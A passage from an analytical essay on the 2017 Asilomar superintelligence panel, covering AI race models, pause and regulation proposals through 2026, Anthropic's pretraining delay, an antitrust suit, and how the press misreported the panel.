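Musk called regulators "a bit of a buzz kill" but said that aircraft, cars, drugs and food all had them because these things could endanger the public. He put AI in the same category and expected it to be regulated.

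### What a lead is worth

Suppose developer A will finish building a superintelligence on 1 January and needs three months to check it properly. If its rival B is six months behind, A can do all the checks and release on 1 April, three months before B has a system. If B is only one month behind, B can skip the checks and release on 1 February, two months before A is ready. A must then either release second or fit three months of checks into less than one month.

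If both developers did the checks, A would finish on 1 April and B on 1 May. Both systems would be safer, and A would still finish a month ahead. Hassabis's agreement or Musk's regulators could get both developers to do this. Bostrom's plan needs neither an agreement nor a regulator, but it does need something like the six-month lead.

Before the panel, Bostrom had co-written a mathematical model of such races, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is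 worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows how skilled the others are, the result is simple:

safety of the leading team = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a team that is 0.2 ahead can afford only 0.2 of safety, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it took more care, the second team could win by dropping its own precautions.

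With an enmity of 0.5, the same leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but would then have only about a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. Halving the enmity therefore lets the leader raise its safety as much as doubling its lead would.

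Long leads are rarer when there are more teams. If the teams' skills fall at random within a range worth 12 months of progress, the best team leads the next by an average of four months when there are two teams and two months when there are five. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when the range of skill is twice the progress a team gives up to be completely safe.

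| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Throughout the table, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when the teams know more. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Without any information, a team can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins, but doing so would certainly make its own AI more dangerous.

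Neither pattern always holds. When skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams reduces the danger, because only unskilled teams take big risks and those teams become less likely to win. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

The model leaves out agreements and inspections, which change the value of knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would harm both. If the risk is low they can race forever, and if it is high they can't, but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder for them to maintain. So ignorance may help rivals without an agreement, but it hurts rivals with one, because each needs to know that the other is keeping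 it.

Fear of a shared disaster can restrain rivals even without a strong treaty. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions the argument that biological weapons have seen little use, even though the treaty against them is weak, partly because they might infect whoever uses them. But this fear restrains only developers who believe in the danger, and some think their own AI poses little risk.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and once both players in a pair had chosen it, they were more likely to keep choosing it. People playing a game risk far less than companies do, but the result suggests a problem with Bostrom's plan, since a leader who slows down gives the developer most tempted to be reckless a chance to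 catch up.

### Hassabis and the pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Tallinn signed it. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei didn't, and no leading laboratory agreed to stop. Musk announced his own AI company that July.

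Hassabis objected that only the people who signed the letter would have stopped, and that nobody could have monitored them. He also thought a long pause could make things worse. If researchers stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, a gifted teenager might have a home computer as powerful as a data centre, and far more people could compete to develop AI. That is a good argument against a ten-year pause that doesn't also limit chips, but a weak one against a six-month pause. Two months after the letter, Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

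Amodei had a different objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because nobody would have known how to use the time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own in any serious way, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

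By January 2026 Hassabis was more open to a pause. When an interviewer asked whether he would advocate one if every other big AI company were willing, he replied, "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis imagined the world's best researchers taking the last steps to AGI together in an international laboratory like CERN. But he said a pause was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. Wright pointed out that the offer was easy to make, since nobody expected the other companies to join.

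In July 2026, Hassabis made a more practical proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would give it their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary. Hassabis told Axios that other laboratory heads broadly agreed, and that he hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

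He still wanted the leading developers to wait together, as he had in 2017, but he now wanted an organisation under government supervision to arrange it. The routine check would last a month, whereas he had originally suggested perhaps three years. A month may be long enough to test whether a model helps people make a virus, but probably not to establish that a superintelligence is safe. A wait of about three years would now depend on the organisation's power to coordinate a slowdown.

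### When an agreement looks like collusion

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer slower progress. When the moderator suggested that Amodei could just slow down, he answered that rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out", as Digital Watch quotes him.

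In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access employees have. He also called for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

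Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, because customers then get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

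The suit therefore threatens the agreement between developers that Hassabis suggested in 2017, but not Bostrom's idea of one developer pausing alone or Musk's idea of regulation. The subscribers' worry is reasonable, because companies that agree to compete less usually do so for their own benefit. A slower race would save these companies a lot of money on chips, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they are being prudent or greedy. But in the race between A and B, a developer with a short lead would risk losing it by slowing down alone.

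A complaint does not establish that anyone broke the law, and the government could remove much of the legal danger by authorising the talks. Amodei had written that the government should mediate the talks "or at least enable" them. A court ruling or a new law would establish whether companies may agree to slow down, but only inspections could test whether they would keep the agreement.

### A developer that delayed by itself

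In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. It was not prompted by an accident. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026).

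This is the best evidence so far for Bostrom's idea that a leading developer could use some of its lead for safety. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, it gave up half that lead without asking anyone else to wait.

However, the delay probably did little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

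Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve future ones. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much such waits would delay superintelligence if developers kept to them until it was built.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
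|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

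Researchers lose less time than one might expect because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so they may share its mistakes. If they are roughly right, even the 60-day wait provides only about a third of a year, while the shorter extension Amodei wanted was a full year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

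But a delay can do more than postpone dangerous AI. Anthropic also gained six weeks to make one model safer and harder to steal, which would be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they otherwise would have. And a company that practises waiting when it loses little by doing so may find it easier to wait when it could lose a lot. Lifland sees this benefit in the 14-day experiment.

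A bigger problem for Bostrom's plan is that a developer has to move fast to build a lead that would later let it slow down. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he argues that a leader can also spread good habits. He asks people who choose a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. That is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in believing it. A developer with a long enough lead would also hold the concentrated power that Musk feared.

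Bostrom's plan will be tested when a leading developer finds a serious fault in its best model while a rival is only weeks behind. If the leader waits and loses its place, other developers will see the risk of waiting.

### Regulators who can refuse

Musk made his case for regulation more fully in July 2017, six months after the panel, when he spoke to American state governors. He said regulators should make every team pause until its AI was safe, according to *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017). If a company paused alone, he said, its shareholders would ask why it wasn't developing AI faster when its competitor was.

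On stage Musk had cited cars, aircraft, drugs and food as precedents for regulating AI. He now stressed that accidents in those industries had never threatened civilisation. Their regulators could learn from disasters. In 1937, for example, a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Musk thought that regulation of AI would come too late if it waited for an equivalent disaster.

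Events in June 2026 supported his belief that governments would act. The American government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, according to Axios, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to release its next model only to partners the government had vetted. So a government can hold back a leading model within a day. But the American government had no established rules for doing so, and it restricted the use of finished models, not the training of better ones.

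The rules that followed were voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to independent audits and to protections against unintended system access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, while backing a rapid expansion of data centres. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

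Audits could help with a later slowdown, because rivals who agree to wait need someone to check that they are waiting. But the accord, whose six signatories included Musk's SpaceX, does not solve Musk's shareholder problem from 2017, since a company that slows down still can't be sure its competitors will too.

Amodei wants a law that would let the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, or from training or using it internally. Lifland supports that power but expects bitter arguments over individual decisions, because nobody can yet measure a model's risk well. Musk's proposal will succeed if an agency can stop a training run over the company's objections and hold its competitors to the same rule.

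### Rivals in other countries

Neither American regulators nor an agreement among American companies can make a Chinese company wait. Amodei estimates that American models are generally at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If making a superintelligence safe takes three months, American developers could all pause for that long and still be ahead, but they would lose their lead long before finishing if it takes five years.

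Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

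Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, as Harris pointed out on stage, so neither man can prove the other wrong yet. A deal with China would be valuable if the work turns out to be slow, but only if each side could verify what the other was training. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents, which wouldn't show whether either had slowed down.

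## How the press reported the panel

The earliest accounts of the panel were little more than the recording and a caption. The blog 33rd Square posted the recording on 1 February 2017, two days after Sam Harris did. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced it on 2 February in a newsletter that opened with the Asilomar Principles, the 23 guidelines from the conference, and then listed five videos with the panel at the top. Pepping reposted the recording on 3 February under a title that mentioned only "Elon Musk & other great minds". FLI, 33rd Square and Pepping all listed the speakers in the same order, with Musk first and Tallinn last.

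Large outlets were more interested in the Principles than in the panel. The organisers' *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (Future of Life Institute, 2018) lists Inverse, Newsweek, Business Insider and The Guardian as having mentioned the Principles. *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) names three of the same outlets. Neither lists any press coverage of the panel.

One news story in early February covered the panel, under the headline "AI leaders: Machines will quickly outsmart us". Nature World News opened an article on 28 February with nearly the same words. That article dates the panel to "earlier this month", but it took place on 7 January, so the writer probably worked from reports published in early February.

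In its coverage of the panel, Marketing AI Institute advised companies to develop the right systems early and gain a "first-mover advantage". On stage, Bostrom had cited the same advantage as a reason to doubt that anyone would slow down. Rufo Guerreschi, who wrote the Trustless Computing Association's account, concluded that most of the speakers saw an urgent need for international governance. The extracts only weakly support this, since they quote just four of the nine speakers. Hassabis comes closest, calling coordination a big issue "on a global scale" and asking for more thought about governance, but he doesn't propose an international regulator.

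By November the press was using the panel to introduce other news. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) opens with the panel, then turns to a magazine interview with Hawking, who wasn't a panelist. The writer admits that headlines like this one are often the "fast-food version of the actual conversations".

The New York Times described the panel in June 2018, seventeen months later. Metz used it as a scene in a feature, titled "Moguls and Killer Robots" in print, about Musk's quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. In July 2017 Zuckerberg had called Musk's views on AI "pretty irresponsible", and Musk had replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

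### Musk and the other eight

Musk was one of nine speakers, but he has about half of the quoted words in Big Think's general article about the panel. Kurzweil and Harris share the rest. Big Think's article about people as cyborgs quotes only Musk from the panel. Metz also quotes only Musk, apart from the "Yes" that the others gave in turn.

Metz doesn't identify anyone else as a panellist. Hassabis and Bostrom appear as conference attendees, Harris appears in a scene at a different conference, and Selman is quoted separately. The article doesn't mention Chalmers, Kurzweil, Russell or Tallinn.

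The press accounts list Russell and Tallinn among the speakers but report nothing that either said on the panel. Big Think's *Jaan Tallinn*, a page that collects the site's articles under his name, lists two pieces about the conference. The summary of one describes Chalmers's warning of a world without consciousness and does not mention Tallinn. The summary of the other names him last, before "and others".

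Writers probably preferred Musk because he was the most famous person on the stage and spoke in short, vivid phrases. Hassabis said that the speed of takeoff would depend on the architecture of the first human-level AI, a useful point but a hard one to fit in a headline.

The choice of quotations also changed how worried Musk seemed. Nature World News presents him as the man who expected machines to overtake people in days. Big Think's cyborg article describes him as "more muted about the threat" than usual, but it omits that remark and his warning that civilization might end.

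### How "could" became "will"

Musk's remark about days was conditional and tentative. He said that if AI became as smart as the smartest human, it "could be only a matter of days" before AI overtook humanity.

Nature World News kept Musk's condition but dropped his "could" and got his comparison wrong. Musk had compared the AI first with one brilliant person and then with all of humanity together. In the article, an AI already smarter than the smartest human needs a few days to become "smarter than anyone", which means the same thing.

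The early-February headline left out the condition as well, and attributed the prediction to "AI leaders" in general. Several speakers had said the step would take years. "Quickly" could mean a few years, so the headline isn't strictly false, but few readers would guess from it that the speakers had disagreed. Marketing AI Institute reports the disagreement and says more than one speaker expected the step to take days, though Musk is the only one it quotes.

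### Errors of fact

The table compares the reports with the facts, including the dates and titles in the Future of Life Institute's programme.

| What happened | What readers learned instead | Account |
|---|---|---|
| FLI released the recording | The Future of Humanity Institute released it | Nature World News |
| The panel took place on 7 January | It took place in February | Nature World News |
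| DeepMind was a London company that belonged to Google | It was "MIT's DeepMind" | Big Think, in both articles |
| "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?" was the title of one session | It was the title of the whole conference | Big Think, in both articles |
| The conference's name was Beneficial AI 2017 | It was "Benevolent AI 2017" | Marketing AI Institute, once |
| Bostrom said superintelligence would "probably" happen | All nine speakers said "yes" | The Next Web |
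| Speakers estimated the time from human-level AI to superintelligence | They predicted when superintelligence would arrive | Big Think, Nature World News, Trustless Computing Association |

Most of the mistakes about names are harmless, and some are easy to explain. Tegmark worked at MIT, and Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute, whose name differs from FLI's by one word. But crediting the video to an Oxford research centre hid from readers that its publisher was a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and that one of the non-profit's founders and one of its largest donors were on the panel.

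The Next Web's mistake matters more. Its writer quotes the question as whether superintelligence is "likely" and concludes from the matching answers that the speakers were "entirely on the same page". But the yes-or-no questions took up only the first three minutes, and the speakers later disagreed about how fast takeoff would be.

Nature World News also says the intelligence explosion will begin once AIs "become sentient". To improve itself, an AI needs skill at designing AI, and it could have that skill without being sentient. Chalmers warned about such machines at the same conference.

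### Days from now, or days from human-level AI

The error about timing changed the meaning of the discussion most. Big Think's general article calls the arrival of superintelligence "just a matter of when" and says that the predictions "ranged from days to years". Read literally, the shortest prediction meant that superintelligence would arrive in January 2017. The article includes enough of Musk's remark for a careful reader to work out what he meant. Guerreschi made the same mistake for the Trustless Computing Association but quoted none of the speakers' estimates, so his readers didn't have that help.

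Suppose a speaker at the 2017 panel expected human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence five years later, in 2065. If a journalist reported only "five years", readers would think the speaker expected superintelligence in 2022. A reader who remembered the article in 2023 would wrongly conclude that the forecast had failed.

The longest estimate is unclear in the same way. Nature World News says that none of the speakers expected superintelligence to take more than 100 years. This could mean that they all expected it to arrive by 2117, or only that they expected takeoff to last no more than 100 years, which is compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2300. The article also says Bostrom expected superintelligence "in the next few decades", which sounds like an arrival date, so the writer may have mixed answers to two different questions. No other account of the panel includes his remark.

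The two readings call for different responses. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a few years away will want emergency measures now. Someone who expects a fast takeoff at an unknown date will want the safety work finished before human-level AI arrives, because there will be no time for it afterwards. The mistake also turns the speakers' answers into predictions of when superintelligence will arrive, which makes "days" sound absurd and hides their actual disagreement. Those who said "days" and those who said "years" disagreed about whether people would have time to step in.

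The mistake probably also made the speakers less believable. Many researchers in 2016 thought human-level AI was decades away. If they then read that nine famous people expected superintelligence within days or years, they could reasonably have stopped reading.

### What people who were there thought

Chalmers gives the harshest verdict, complaining that the "very male and very crowded" panel "didn't really work". He is kinder about some other events in *conversations, debates, and panels*. He calls one conversation about consciousness "pretty engaging" and another group "nice", and he blames an overnight flight for making him "only borderline coherent" at one panel.

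He doesn't explain what went wrong at Asilomar, but the crowding could account for much of it, because it left the speakers little time to answer one another. That partly excuses the journalists, since if Musk says "days", somebody else says "years" and the discussion moves on, a reporter can quote both but has no argument to explain.

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, published ten notes on the conference on 6 February. The panel appears only in a photograph and a joke. He suggests that attendees could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployed Go players, and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they "happened to be in the area". The conference's policy against reporting who said what may explain why he wrote so little about the panel.

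Alexander was enthusiastic about the whole conference and saw it partly as the moment when AI safety research came into the open. He reported that the audience warmly welcomed a talk on ending the taboo around the field. The speaker mentioned a young researcher who had hidden his study of AI safety from his professor, and who later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

Two other favourable verdicts, both on the conference as a whole rather than the panel in particular, came from people with a stake in the event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the conference "an important moment in the development of AI". His centre had helped develop the Principles, and Tallinn co-founded both the centre and FLI. In FLI's annual report, Tegmark called the conference "a milestone in mainstreaming AGI safety". As evidence, he noted that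 the institute's 2015 open letter had only vague language about keeping AI beneficial, whereas the Principles mention superintelligence and existential risk by name.

### Respectable subject or celebrity news

The panel probably helped make the subject respectable. A taboo can survive when most people privately reject it, as long as each of them thinks the others accept it. The young researcher and his professor were in this position. A public recording helps weaken such a taboo because anyone who watches it knows that colleagues can watch it too. After January 2017, a student who wanted to study superintelligence could point to an hour in which the head of DeepMind and a co-author of the standard textbook discussed it seriously.

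By early 2018 more than 1,200 AI researchers had signed the Principles, which mention superintelligence. Their signatures are better evidence about the conference than about the panel. They aren't conclusive even about the conference, because the signatories endorsed all 23 principles together and some may have cared mainly about privacy or weapons.

Metz found support for both sides in 2018. Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at Bostrom's institute, said that people could now discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction", though he didn't credit the panel with the change. Etzioni, who had attended the conference, still dismissed worry about superintelligence as a fringe position among AI scientists.

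The coverage itself is evidence that the panel became celebrity news. Metz reported in a feature that two billionaires had insulted each other, but did not mention that the speakers at Asilomar had disagreed about takeoff. The feature ends more soberly, with Hassabis telling Metz that he considered both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme and that people should use the quiet years to prepare.

Musk's fame probably drew much of the panel's audience, and some of those viewers must have stayed to hear other speakers, such as Selman. FLI counted more than 300,000 views of the recording by February 2018. Only six of the videos it posted in 2017 had passed 10,000, so most of the conference's talks had less than a thirtieth of the panel's views.

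The panel's audience was still small compared with those for FLI's most popular work. Tegmark's short video about superintelligence, made with the YouTube channel MinutePhysics, had more than 700,000 views. *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute fictional film about killer drones that FLI made with Russell, had about 60 million across several platforms, or 200 times as many as the panel. Reporters covering the panel almost ignored Russell, but he reached far more people that year through the film. These figures don't measure how many viewers watched to the end, which is a bigger problem for an hour-long video.

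### Whether it changed anyone's mind

View counts can't show whether anyone changed their mind. FLI's 2017 online survey about superintelligence, which accompanied Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, can't show this either. More than 50,000 people visited it, but respondents chose to take part, and there was no earlier round to compare their answers with.

The surveys of machine-learning researchers are more useful because AI Impacts repeated the 2016 questions in 2022. The date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task hardly changed, but the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 69%. If the panel influenced researchers at all, it more likely affected their concern about safety than the dates they expected.

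Many other things could have made researchers more worried in the six years between the surveys, including much better language models. In July 2017, as Morris reported in Fortune, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilisation. Tegmark's book came out in August and became a bestseller, and *Slaughterbots* followed in November. A researcher who grew more worried that year could have seen the panel and all of these, and the surveys included no question about which had influenced them.
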